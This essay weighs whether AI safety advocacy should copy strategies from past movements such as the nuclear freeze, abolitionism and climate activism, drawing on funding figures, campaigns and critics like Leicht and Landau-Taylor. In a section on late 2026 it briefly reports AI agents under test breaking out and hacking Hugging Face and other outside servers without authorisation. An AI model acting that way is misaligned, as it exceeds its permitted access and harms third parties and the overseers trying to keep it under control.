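# Whether AI safety is a distinctive cause or should borrow strategies from other movements

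## What AI safety is as a cause, and what borrowing a strategy means

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. The name also covers the people and organisations working on it. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, an academic survey of the field, Campos and Schiff list its main concerns: attacks on physical and financial infrastructure, manipulation of people, biological weapons, cyber warfare, and "rogue" AI systems that escape human direction. They distinguish the field from AI ethics, which concentrates on bias, transparency and the distribution of power. The two fields have overlapping goals, but their members have quarrelled over which problems deserve attention and money.

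People who work on AI safety also disagree about how to pursue it, including whether to borrow strategies from earlier movements. Some think the cause can copy what worked for campaigns against slavery, nuclear weapons or fossil fuels. Others think AI differs from those subjects in ways that make copying useless or harmful. A movement here means a sustained, organised effort by people outside the formal decision-making process to change what governments, companies or the public do. AI safety has fitted that description only recently, having been for most of its history a research community with some wealthy supporters.

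### Who takes part, and with how much money

The field started small. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and the institute turned to the dangers of such AI only in 2005. Researchers now work on those dangers at universities, non-profit laboratories and state bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Policy groups draft rules and lobby for them, and groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI hold street protests. Many participants work for the AI companies, where they do safety research on the systems that worry them.

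Roughly 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organisations in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. PauseAI accounted for about 20 of the total. These numbers are rough because they miss academics who do safety work under another name and include some institutes that spend much of their time on other things. The supply of researchers is growing fast, and training fellowships may produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026.

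Funding has grown even faster. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation's head of AI safety grantmaking reports commitments of $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion for 2026. Commitments in August 2026 alone came to $352 million. Campos and Schiff put the foundation's total giving to the field up to 2023 at $330 million.

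The *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people who seek or give grants, has a wider tally. After Coefficient Giving, the largest expected sums for 2026 are from Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to major donors ($350 million), and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI ($250 million). The entries total about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Many are guesses and some money is counted twice, so the totals are reliable only to an order of magnitude. Even so, funding is clearly concentrated, with more than half of the 2026 money expected from Coefficient Giving, which depends mainly on two donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Campos and Schiff consider such dependence a weakness and cite the scandal around the donor Sam Bankman-Fried.

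Public campaigning appears to get a much smaller share. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to a new organisation for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Irreplaceable, an advocacy group that wants a halt to frontier AI (the most capable systems at any given time), opened a "seven-figure" campaign around the start of December 2026, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). It is unclear who pays for the campaign. Protos' hostile article *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* notes that the group names no donors and shares a strategist with the Center for AI Safety, an established research and advocacy organisation.

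### Inside and outside strategies

An inside strategy seeks change through expert advice, lobbying, research and jobs in government or companies. An outside strategy uses public pressure, such as protests, boycotts, ballot measures and mass membership. Insiders lose most of their influence when the people in charge stop listening to them. Outsiders rely on having many supporters and being able to penalize decision-makers for their choices. Many movements have used both strategies at once.

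AI safety relied for years on the inside strategy. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article based on interviews with people on several sides of the question, credits that strategy with helping to produce President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute, and the testing and transparency requirements in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It also describes these gains as fragile. The Trump administration rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its Act. Gains made this way can be lost when the officials who granted them leave office, which is one reason some in the field began to want voters' support.

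AI safety advocates began turning to the public in 2023, when an open letter demanded a pause in AI development, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could warn of the risks, and the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement about extinction. Funders shifted money towards policy. A few people took up street activism, though Campos and Schiff found the resulting movement very small and composed overwhelmingly of experts. In 2025 a handful of activists went on hunger strike against AI companies. By 2026 trade unions and religious bodies were signing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside PauseAI. Gold's *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (2026) reported that the group Guardrails Action was threatening election candidates with "active, mobilized opposition" if they would not commit to safety regulation. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan*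 calls for building a mass base in 2026 and securing binding federal rules by January 2030. Protest turnout has been small compared with these ambitions. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports more than 300 people at a London march in February 2026 and "hundreds" at another in November.

Whatever its strategy, a campaign needs an ask, a specific demand such as a law or a company pledge. The best-known ask in AI safety is a pause, meaning a temporary or conditional halt to the development of the most capable AI systems. Some campaigners want a moratorium until developers can guarantee the safety of their next systems. Irreplaceable's director, Phil Aroneanu, wants one that would give Congress time to write good law. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to permanently outlaw superintelligence (AI more capable than humans) goes beyond a pause, while a company that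 holds back one model for a few weeks has done much less than pause.

The call for a pause on AI development has spread from the 2023 open letter to electoral politics. WKAR's *Lawrence calls for pause on advanced AI development, federal jobs program* (2026) reports that William Lawrence, a candidate for the US House, adopted it in September 2026. He won his seat in November, but this is weak evidence that supporting a pause wins votes, because he built his candidacy around opposition to local data centres.

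### Four things a movement can borrow

Advice to learn from another movement often leaves open what exactly one should take from it. The writer Erik Hoel, whom Transformer quotes, urged AI safety advocates in 2023 to see what works for climate activists, "which is basically panic, lobbying, and outrage." That is a list of methods, and it leaves aside what climate activists were demanding or how they had organised themselves. At least four things are available to a borrower:

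- An aim is the state of affairs a movement finally wants. In 1980 the defence analyst Randall Forsberg published a "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race"; one of the partners in a 2026 walkout over AI goes by the name Stop the AI Race.
- An ask is the specific demand. Forsberg's was a ban by both the United States and the Soviet Union on further testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, and the slogan of Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* is "Freeze AI Now".
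- A tactic is a way of pressing the ask. Michael Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, took the hunger strike from Gandhi.
- A form of organisation is the way a movement arranges its people, money and allies. Irreplaceable began with veterans of the climate groups Sunrise Movement and 350.org, and it is assembling the sort of coalition they knew, with a nurses' union and student groups in it.

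A lesson can hold at one of these levels and fail at another. The hunger strike, for example, is an easy tactic for any cause to copy, since it requires only someone willing to fast and people who notice. But recent climate hunger strikers were pressing governments, whereas the AI strikers addressed the companies. A company racing its rivals may be unable to grant what a government could, however much attention the fast attracts. Evidence that hunger strikes have influenced governments is therefore of little use in predicting whether they will influence an AI company.

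British abolitionism raises a different difficulty, which is its pace. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, draws hope from the movement, and its form of organisation looks usable. A small circle that included former slaves, lawyers and members of parliament lobbied legislators while popular support grew around them. But the Act that prohibited the slave trade came twenty years after the abolitionists' committee was founded in 1787, and slavery itself lasted about three decades more. People who expect human-level AI within a few years could organise the same way, but they could not wait that long for results.

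The same distinction helps in assessing criticism. Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, recommends the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s as a model and praises its ask for being simple and two-sided. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, responds with the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". That verdict is about the ask, so it could be right even if every march and ballot measure had done all that its organisers hoped. The crowd that filled Central Park doesn't refute it, and a bad ask wouldn't prove that the marches were badly run.

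Some borrowing happens without any argument from history, because organisers bring their habits with them when they change causes. In *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, Shapira interviews Brendan Steinhauser, who helped build the conservative Tea Party movement and now recruits Republicans, parents and religious leaders to the fight against AI catastrophe. People like him will use the methods they know, whether or not anyone has shown that those methods suit AI.

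### Why the question is live in late 2026

In July 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke out of an internal test at OpenAI and into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had been prompted to look for ways to hack, but no one had authorised them to attack another company. WKAR reports that models under test at Anthropic also hacked outside servers. OpenAI later paused some of its training. At the end of November, Denar's *Anthropic и OpenАi повторно предупредуваат за ризиците од пребрзиот развој*, relaying Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic had delayed a new model by at least six weeks and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the US government to have the power to halt dangerous development. The government does not yet have that power. Six technology executives signed an accord on AI with President Trump in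 September, but it is voluntary. A bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sponsor of a broader oversight bill was rewriting it without the agreement of her Republican co-author.

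Campaigners therefore have a danger they can point to, a worried public, and a legislature about to change hands, since Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 while Trump remains president. The Associated Press cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". In an exit poll reported in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure doesn't separate concern about losing control of AI from concern about electricity bills. People hope earlier movements can help them answer questions such as how much of this feeling an AI safety campaign could use, and for which demand.

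### The question for the cases

The useful question is which of other movements' aims, demands, tactics and forms of organisation would still work for AI safety when the circumstances that helped them elsewhere are absent or different. Asking whether AI safety is unique will not settle much, since every cause is unique in some respect. Six cases are relevant because each tests a feature that people say sets AI apart.

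The nuclear freeze campaign concerned a technology of mass destruction held by rival powers, and AI campaigners have already chosen it as a model. The European campaign against genetically modified crops opposed a commercial technology whose feared harms lay mostly in the future. American environmentalism is as much a warning as a model, because climate became a partisan issue in the United States. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US says his side must avoid that outcome "at all costs". Campaigns over farmed animals show what small groups can get companies to concede, and Campos and Schiff point out that AI safety, too, is largely a problem of how a few corporations behave. Scientists who restrained their own field are the nearest precedent for people who warn about a technology while they build it. AI safety's own campaigns since 2023 can be studied without analogy, though their record is short.

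These six were chosen for their relevance, and several are famous partly because they achieved something. The share of them that succeeded is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often movements succeed.

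## The arguments that AI safety is unlike other causes, and the replies

People who want AI safety to learn from earlier movements point out that its difficulties are ordinary. The companies it opposes are far richer than it is, most of the public gives the subject little thought, and its members disagree over whether to ask for modest rules or for a halt. Climate campaigners have faced much the same problems. *Notes from the other existential risk* (2026) is by a campaigner who spent most of a career trying to make people and businesses care about climate change, then read about AI safety as a newcomer and found the form of its debates familiar. Organisers learn to recruit, negotiate and hold a coalition together through practice, and much of that skill should carry over. Some advocates of a mass movement therefore want AI safety to use existing methods rather than invent its own, and would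 pair would-be activists with experienced organisers from causes such as animal advocacy.

In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), Social Change Lab, a group that studies how movements start and why they succeed or fail, names five ingredients that it thinks decide whether any movement takes off. The first is a shared grievance. The second is a trigger event, an accident, scandal or revelation that quickly brings in many people and amplifies what existing groups have been saying, as the Chernobyl disaster did for opponents of nuclear power. The third is leaders with a compelling story that connects scattered complaints. The last two are resources, such as money and media attention, and political opportunities, which arise when institutions are open to change.

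AI safety lacked several of these ingredients in 2025. Most people were more impressed by chatbots than afraid of them, no trigger event had occurred, and no one had played the role for AI that Greta Thunberg played for climate. The list is a plausible account of how movements begin, but the article illustrates it with movements that grew and names none that had all five ingredients and still faded. The list also explains growth more than results, and a movement can draw large crowds without changing any laws.

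AI campaigners already borrow from this kind of research. Da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), draw on the strategist Bill Moyer's view that a lasting movement needs four groups: citizens who treat the concern as normal, change agents who organise them, reformers who work inside institutions, and rebels who force the issue from the margins. PauseAI claims the role of change agent. It also borrows the sociologist Charles Tilly's idea that politicians notice a movement for its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. These ideas came from other movements, so their usefulness here depends on how closely AI safety resembles those movements.

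Sceptics reply that AI safety differs from earlier causes in ways that make those causes' strategies unsuitable. Of the eight claimed differences that recur, seven are supposed obstacles and the last, about political parties, is a supposed advantage. The table states each one so that historical evidence could count against it.

| Claimed difference | What a past case could show against it |
|---|---|
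| The first great failure may be irreversible | Campaigners won limits on an irreversible danger before it struck |
| There are years, not decades | A campaign went from launch to binding result within a few years |
| The harm is mostly not yet visible | The public mobilised against a harm that was still largely a forecast |
| Useful asks keep changing and progress cannot be measured | A movement changed its main ask, or had no visible measure of success, and stayed effective |
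| Those who warn also build, fund or work for the industry | People inside a field secured restraint that cost the field something |
| Rivalry punishes restraint by one side | Rivals accepted limits together, or one accepted them alone without losing its position |
| Warnings may attract investment and speed the technology | Public alarm about a powerful technology slowed investment in it |
| A threat to everyone should divide no one by party | Voters split by party over a danger that they all shared |

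### A danger that may come once, soon and unseen

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the main proponent of the argument from irreversibility. Engineers usually learn from failure, but he expects that if an AI system much more capable than people escaped control, nobody would be left to learn from the failure. He wrote in 2023 that getting anything right on "the first really critical try" is an extraordinary thing to ask.

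The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025) that AI safety may not gain political strength from early harms, as many causes do. Natural disasters help environmentalists, and American support for nuclear power fell sharply after the accident at Three Mile Island. But AI, he writes, "could go well up until it goes really badly". The first serious accident might be a catastrophe, in which case waiting for an accident to build support would be a poor strategy.

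Others doubt that the danger would stay hidden for so long. In a forum discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a critical essay by Ben Landau-Taylor, one commenter expected a dangerous technology to produce many warning signs that do damage without wiping out humanity. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face fits that expectation because it was serious but survivable. But one survivable accident can't show that such an accident will always come before a catastrophic one. People also learn nothing from a small failure unless they recognise that it is related to the larger one.

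Irreversibility is not unique to AI. Dahlgren observes in *Is AI safety the new climate change?* that climate debates also centre on a point of no return. The difference, if there is one, is that a warming climate does visible damage long before any such point, while AI might not.

The shortage of time is a separate problem. Landau-Taylor (2025) reports that the people he calls "AI Doomers" expect superintelligence perhaps within three to five years and probably within a few decades, though he thinks no sound argument supports any date. Social Change Lab replies that movements can grow very quickly. Thunberg sat alone outside the Swedish parliament in 2018, and within about a year school strikes had spread around the world and Extinction Rebellion had disrupted central London. But the group also says that decades of grassroots work and scientific warnings preceded this growth. The climate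 example shows how fast a prepared movement can grow, so it offers limited reassurance to one starting almost from nothing.

Da Rui and Fournes accept this but argue that it is a reason to start at once, because a movement has to build the capacity to use a sudden opening before it comes. They report that PauseAI has built a presence in more than 15 countries since 2023 on less than $600,000, and that it has run a campaign across 12 national groups. That is a lot of organisation for the money, though the figures come from an appeal for funds. After three years' work, the largest protest they could cite drew only a few hundred people. Uncertainty about the deadline supports their case better than this record does, because someone who thinks advanced AI will probably come soon, but might take decades, has reason to put some money into slow work.

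Social Change Lab itself stresses that the invisibility of the harm is an obstacle. People find it hard to picture machines surpassing humans, and harder to feel anything about it. The resistance to AI that the group could point to in 2025 was about more immediate problems. Hollywood writers and actors went on strike in 2023 partly because studios might replace them with AI-generated scripts and digital likenesses. Google employees walked out over a Pentagon project that used AI in warfare. Activists rallied around Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him.

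The group's remedy is to connect such episodes to the larger danger. That might bring people in, but joining to protect actors' jobs does not make them fear the loss of control over AI. The Hugging Face breach was closer to what AI safety advocates had warned of, but it lacked a person like Williams whose story anyone could follow.

### Leicht's case against building a movement

The claim that useful asks keep changing begins a longer argument against popular organising. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Leicht argues that technical arguments about loss of control will never attract enough people to build a movement, so organisers will need simple messages that draw on what people already feel about jobs, inequality, the environment and technology companies. In Leicht's account, those who join will commit to a vague idea and a specific ask. They will judge the movement by whether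 it wins that ask, so leaders who change it will look like traitors.

AI safety, however, has to change its demands, because which policies would help depends on things like how good Chinese models are and how developers divide their computing power between training models and running them. Leicht gives two examples of demands that became outdated: a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and rules triggered when a developer uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model. By 2025, a movement built around either would have been stuck with a demand he considers unworkable. The movement could ask for things like transparency rules and whistleblower protections, but he thinks these are too small to rally anyone.

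PauseAI tries to avoid this problem by keeping its demand fixed and general. It wants a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, anchored in a binding international treaty, and doesn't specify a particular model or amount of computing. This demand should stay relevant longer than Leicht's examples, but it leaves the hard definitions to whoever drafts the treaty. Keeping it fixed is also in some tension with Da Rui and Fournes's view that the pause is an instrument, and that they would back a better one if it emerged. Supporters they had recruited to demand a pause might not follow them, as Leicht predicts.

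Leicht's main example of a movement breaking up over such a change is contested. He cites the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one demand but could not unite them behind another. One of his readers replied that much of the coalition has since regrouped under the same leader, who tells them that elites thwarted Brexit. The reader added that goals that keep expanding in this way seldom produce good policy.

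Small expert groups don't always adjust as easily as Leicht supposed, either. Leicht's *The Flood* (2026) describes a federal draft that would have strengthened and funded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, in exchange for overriding many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety policy groups forcefully rejected the draft because of the override. They may have been right, since they might have got better terms later. But they were professional advocates, and a year earlier Leicht had credited such advocates with a flexibility that crowds lack.

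Another difficulty is that nobody can see whether the risk of human extinction is falling. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can tell whether they are still making progress as they move from seat belts to car design to speed limits. In AI safety, some apparent victories may even be setbacks. For example, a company that withholds a powerful model from the public might keep using it internally, where outsiders can't examine it.

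Nobody can observe the probability of an AI catastrophe, which is a handicap for a movement that must choose between policies. This problem is probably not unique to AI safety. Nobody can observe the probability of nuclear war either, although people can count warheads. AI safety advocates could count security breaches, inspections or models that developers tested before release, but each is a poor measure of the risk. Reports of AI incidents might rise because systems had become more dangerous or because companies had become more honest.

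Leicht argues that a movement without a clear ask or measure is easy to capture, because adjacent grievances about corporate power, bias or the environment are easier to explain and more useful to politicians. A legislator who hears only that people want AI regulated can satisfy them with a law that does nothing about catastrophe. He fears that by the 2028 election the movement could be a bundle of populist commitments, of which safety is only one.

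Senator Sanders's bill for a moratorium on data centres provides some evidence on this. A commenter on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* (2026) quotes a summary from the senator's website, which says the bill would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without laws that protect humanity from existential risk and also protect workers and the environment. So the coalition has not pushed the safety concern out of the text. But the clause could still be negotiated away, and it doesn't address the use of dangerous models inside the companies that build them.

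Causes that avoid mass organizing can also be captured. Landau-Taylor recounts how groups worried about bias and misinformation adopted the name "AI safety", and how its original users then switched to "AI alignment" and lost control of that name too. This happened while the field was a small community of experts, before anyone had tried to build a mass movement.

Leicht's fourth worry is that a movement will look manufactured. He argues that the Senate rejected a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 because senators believed the opposition was genuine. A politician treats 5,000 activists as a sign of the wider public mood rather than as votes to win, and he will stop doing so if he learns that a foundation recruited them. Opponents could then dismiss even spontaneous support as the work of the same donors.

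The argument depends on people discovering something embarrassing, so it is strongest against groups that conceal their backers. Irreplaceable, whose donors are unknown, is more exposed to it than a volunteer group with a small published budget. The argument is weaker against organising in general, because practically every movement has had paid staff, patrons or both. Leicht says he objects to incubating a movement strategically, not to involving the public. But politicians may not act on public concern until someone organises it. Da Rui and Fournes report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI at its Brussels conference and asked for more public support. She is one legislator, and the group telling the story is using it to raise money, but politicians commonly want public support before they act.

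Finally, Leicht expects guilt by association. Few people know the field well, so its most visible members will define it, and protests attract coverage that research doesn't. He accepts that radical groups can benefit moderate ones (the radical flank effect) if the public can tell them apart, but shared donors and a shared name would make that hard in AI safety. PauseAI tries to manage the problem by keeping its protests respectable and refusing to ally with groups it expects to foster violence. However, it can't control whom journalists or opponents group it with.

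Only the changing asks and the missing measure of success are supposed to be special to AI. Movements in general risk capture, suspicions about money and embarrassing allies. Leicht himself says that movements built on populist feeling often take on many other commitments, and he compares the problem of embarrassing allies to the one environmental protest raises. This part of his case against a movement therefore relies on AI safety being like other causes. If it is, how other movements handled those hazards is also relevant.

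He instead recommends narrow groups with their own constituencies, focused on issues such as copyright or work. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that made progress by working on legislation about child sexual abuse material. Such groups would be harder to capture and would do less damage to safety organisations if they misbehaved. But they would share a problem that he finds in the mass movement. Artists who organise over copyright have no particular reason to fight for rules on loss of control, and a politician can satisfy them without supporting such rules.

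### People who warn about a technology while building it

Landau-Taylor's history of AI safety is largely a list of people who founded or helped the companies they wanted to restrain, which is unusual among reformers. Peter Thiel, a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events and became the company's first investor. Jaan Tallinn, another donor to the cause, was also an important early investor in DeepMind. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference and co-founded OpenAI months later. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, directed $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and Open Philanthropy's leader, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. From 2015 to 2022 effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, invited AI companies to recruit at their conferences.

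Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) charged that some of those who warn of extinction are among the industry's biggest champions. A later example is Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, which builds AI. In *Import AI 458*, he insists that society must reckon with where AI is heading and cannot treat it as a normal technology.

These ties give people access and technical knowledge that an outside movement would lack, and a researcher who leaves a company over safety can be a powerful witness. But the ties also give the public a reason to doubt the warnings. The history of other sciences can help to show whether this mixture has ever produced real restraint.

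Landau-Taylor goes further and argues that the warnings themselves sped up AI, because telling ambitious people that a technology will be supremely powerful makes some of them want to build it. He says he raised this in 2013 with two leaders of the rationalist community, Yudkowsky's intellectual circle, and both thought it plausible that their campaign would make matters worse. He now expects governments to react as the entrepreneurs did. Once the United States is persuaded that AI is too important to leave to private companies, he predicts, it will fund AI for military purposes, as he says it has done with every powerful new technology for a century.

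The personal connections are good evidence that safety ideas influenced the founders, but they don't show how much later AI would have arrived if nobody had issued a warning. Other people wanted to build it for money or out of curiosity, and Landau-Taylor does not estimate what they would have done. The effect of warnings has probably also shrunk, since an investor who might have first heard of superintelligence in an alarming lecture in 2013 would get the idea from AI products in 2026.

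His generalisation about governments is too strong. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe how the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and the executive branch later undid those restrictions. The government also built nuclear weapons while working to stop others from getting them. Campaigners who persuade officials that AI is important could therefore bring about a military programme, restrictions or both, and what they ask for has some influence on the outcome.

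Landau-Taylor also objects that nobody can explain why slowing AI down to gain more time would lead to better decisions. He thinks American institutions are getting worse. The commenter who expects warning signs gives a reason that doesn't depend on better institutions. If failures get progressively larger, slower development leaves more time between them to correct mistakes.

*Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024) calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises large sums, places people in governments and companies, recruits students, favours people who share its views for jobs and grants, and tries to keep some research and models from release. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote this, concedes that nobody achieves anything without seeking some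 power. But he thinks AI safety seeks more than most advocacy groups do, because its members judge actions by their consequences, feel unusual urgency and responsibility, and concentrate on elites who share their motives. Outsiders can't easily distinguish this from self-interest, and they push back.

A critic answered that environmentalism belongs at least in the same tier. It has deadlines, with 2030 often given as the point of no return, and elite bodies such as the Club of Rome, which tried to move the policy of the OECD, a group of rich countries, towards lower growth. The critic also blamed the movement for coercive mass sterilisation, which is far beyond anything AI safety has done. Ngo replied that he had written "most" groups, that movements vary in too many ways for comparing two of them to settle much, and that he would add rapid growth to his reasons. Neither had measured anything,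 and the critic acknowledged that doing so properly would take a great many sociologists.

The comparison does show that seeking influence through elites is not new. Ngo's advice is useful even if his ranking is wrong. He recommends informing the public and preventing concentrations of power, because people are less likely to see such work as a grab for control. This advice is in tension with Leicht's view that popular organising would destroy the field's credibility. But an elite strategy can damage credibility too. In a later comment, Ngo said the most important lesson of the past decade was how AI companies captured "AI safety".

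### Rivals and parties

A company that stops developing AI may only lose its customers to a competitor, and a country that stops may fall behind a hostile one. Some company leaders and policymakers continue for this reason, believing the outcome would be worse if they stopped. Narayanan and Kapoor add that limits on AI would be harder to enforce than limits on nuclear weapons, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make, while the techniques for building AI are well known. They estimate that openly available models trail the best ones by months at most.

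Da Rui and Fournes agree that pausing alone is not a lasting solution. They treat the AI race as a coordination problem, in which many participants would stop if they were sure the others would too. They propose a treaty with verification and a standing body to enforce it. The treaty would need a visible public mandate, agreement among elites that a pause is the responsible course, political will in several major powers, a technical framework ready for use, and organisations able to turn a trigger event into action. PauseAI offers to help with the public mandate, the international political will and the readiness for a trigger event.

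Since all five conditions must hold together, strong support in one country could achieve very little. The method also suits some countries less than others, because politicians who don't depend on voters have less to fear when voters organise. Da Rui and Fournes make a stronger argument when they say that belief in an unstoppable race helps to keep the race going. Earlier campaigners also faced rival states and competing firms, so whether AI is different depends on how much competition limits what each state or firm can do, and on whether a given demand applies to one competitor or to all of them.

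Some people hope AI safety can escape party politics because an AI beyond human control would threaten Republicans and Democrats alike. Polling gives this hope some support. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. But overall support of 80% is compatible with a sizeable gap between the parties. The question also combined safety with data security, and people who favour rules need not favour a pause.

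Early in the second Trump administration, Leicht was pessimistic about the political prospects of AI safety. He wrote in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that Republicans associated it with Biden-era regulation, while Democrats did not care enough to campaign on it. The cause therefore risked Republican retaliation but would gain little from a Democratic victory. He thought quiet bipartisan deals were possible for cheap measures, but many of the measures advocates wanted were expensive, which made it more likely that one party would turn them into a political issue. By 2026 he saw a different division. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* summarises his later view as being that a pause appeals to the radical wings of both parties but not to centrists.

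A reader who later reviewed Ngo's post thought the whole discussion had underestimated polarisation, the process by which opinion on an issue comes to follow party membership. The reader argued that Americans are so thoroughly sorted by party that any issue will divide them once it becomes prominent, unless the electoral system changes. AI safety would then face a trade-off, because the prominence it needs to get laws passed would also divide people by party. This prediction may be too sweeping, and a bill's fate depends on more than the average voter. Still, the fact that a threat affects everyone is weak protection against polarisation, since climate change does too and Americans are divided over it.

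### Whether "AI is different" can be tested

In *But AI is Different*, AgentMa (2026) objects to the habit of claiming exceptions for AI. When a sceptic says that people have long controlled other intelligent beings, the believer answers that superintelligence will be more capable and more alien. If the sceptic says that shortages of computing power will hold AI back, the believer answers that a sufficiently intelligent system will find a way round them. AgentMa calls this reasoning self-sealing because the believer can remove AI from any reference class (the set of past cases used to estimate what a new one will do) by imagining a system too powerful for the comparison to hold. No observation could then count against the claim, and well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk of disaster at 1% or at 50%.

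AgentMa also notes that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with full archives to consult. If explaining the past is this hard, predicting an unprecedented system by deduction should be harder.

A commenter, Vivek S, replies that some questions have no useful historical data. He says past technologies are a good guide to how fast businesses will adopt AI, but a poor guide to whether AI will automate all human intellectual work, because electricity and television had no comparable means of doing so. For that question, and for the chance that people lose control, he sees no alternative to conceptual argument, with humility about the results. In another comment under *But AI is Different*, Luci, a self-described autonomous AI agent, argues that putting AI into a reference class takes as much confidence as taking it out of one. Luci infers that wide uncertainty favours caution,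 but that doesn't follow without some account of the downsides of caution.

AgentMa's complaint is fair against anyone who answers every comparison by imagining a more powerful AI. It has less force against most of the eight claimed differences, because they concern what campaigners, companies and voters do, which is documented. The point about slavery is also a problem for people who want to borrow strategies from other movements. If historians can't agree on why slavery ended, campaigners should be cautious about claiming that abolitionism shows which tactic works.

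In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case that AI is comparable to earlier technologies. They use the title phrase to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future, and recommend how to treat it. A normal technology, in their sense, is a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policy or a technical breakthrough. They count electricity and the internet as normal, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

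Their prediction depends on treating the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products and the slow adoption of those products as separate processes. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to get much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work around the motors. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

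Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt sudden mass unemployment but a weaker reason to doubt catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this in their 2026 essay, noting that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. For misuse, they argue separately that society can make itself resilient. Defenders have coped with powerful tools for finding software flaws by using the same tools, and better screening of synthetic DNA orders would hinder a biological attack whether or not the attacker used AI. They regard restrictions on what companies may release as extraordinary measures, which need strong justification because they act on anticipated harms, burden people who have done nothing wrong, or bypass ordinary lawmaking. A pause enacted by Congress would do the first two but not the third.

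Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) prompted that essay. Thompson accepts their view of the labour market, but he thinks AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) adds that a transformation can be gradual and still differ in kind from earlier ones. The original essay's claim that AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it, and much less while companies develop it, has become harder to defend, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were under test. One incident doesn't refute a prediction about decades, but slow adoption does nothing to prevent this sort of harm.

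Campaigners who see AI as a normal technology would still borrow from other fields, but they would look to road safety, medical regulation and computer security, and ask for inspections and stronger defences. Those who expect superintelligence will look to nuclear arms control and ask for a treaty.

### New technology, old politics

People on both sides often infer a claim about politics from a claim about the technology. The claim that AI may become more capable than any human, for example, does not imply that a mass movement cannot get AI regulated. That depends on legislators, voters, companies and donors. Nuclear weapons were unprecedented in 1945, but the people who tried to limit them still circulated petitions, lobbied Congress and argued about how moderate to be. An ordinary technology could also have unusual politics, for example if its leading critics owned shares in it.

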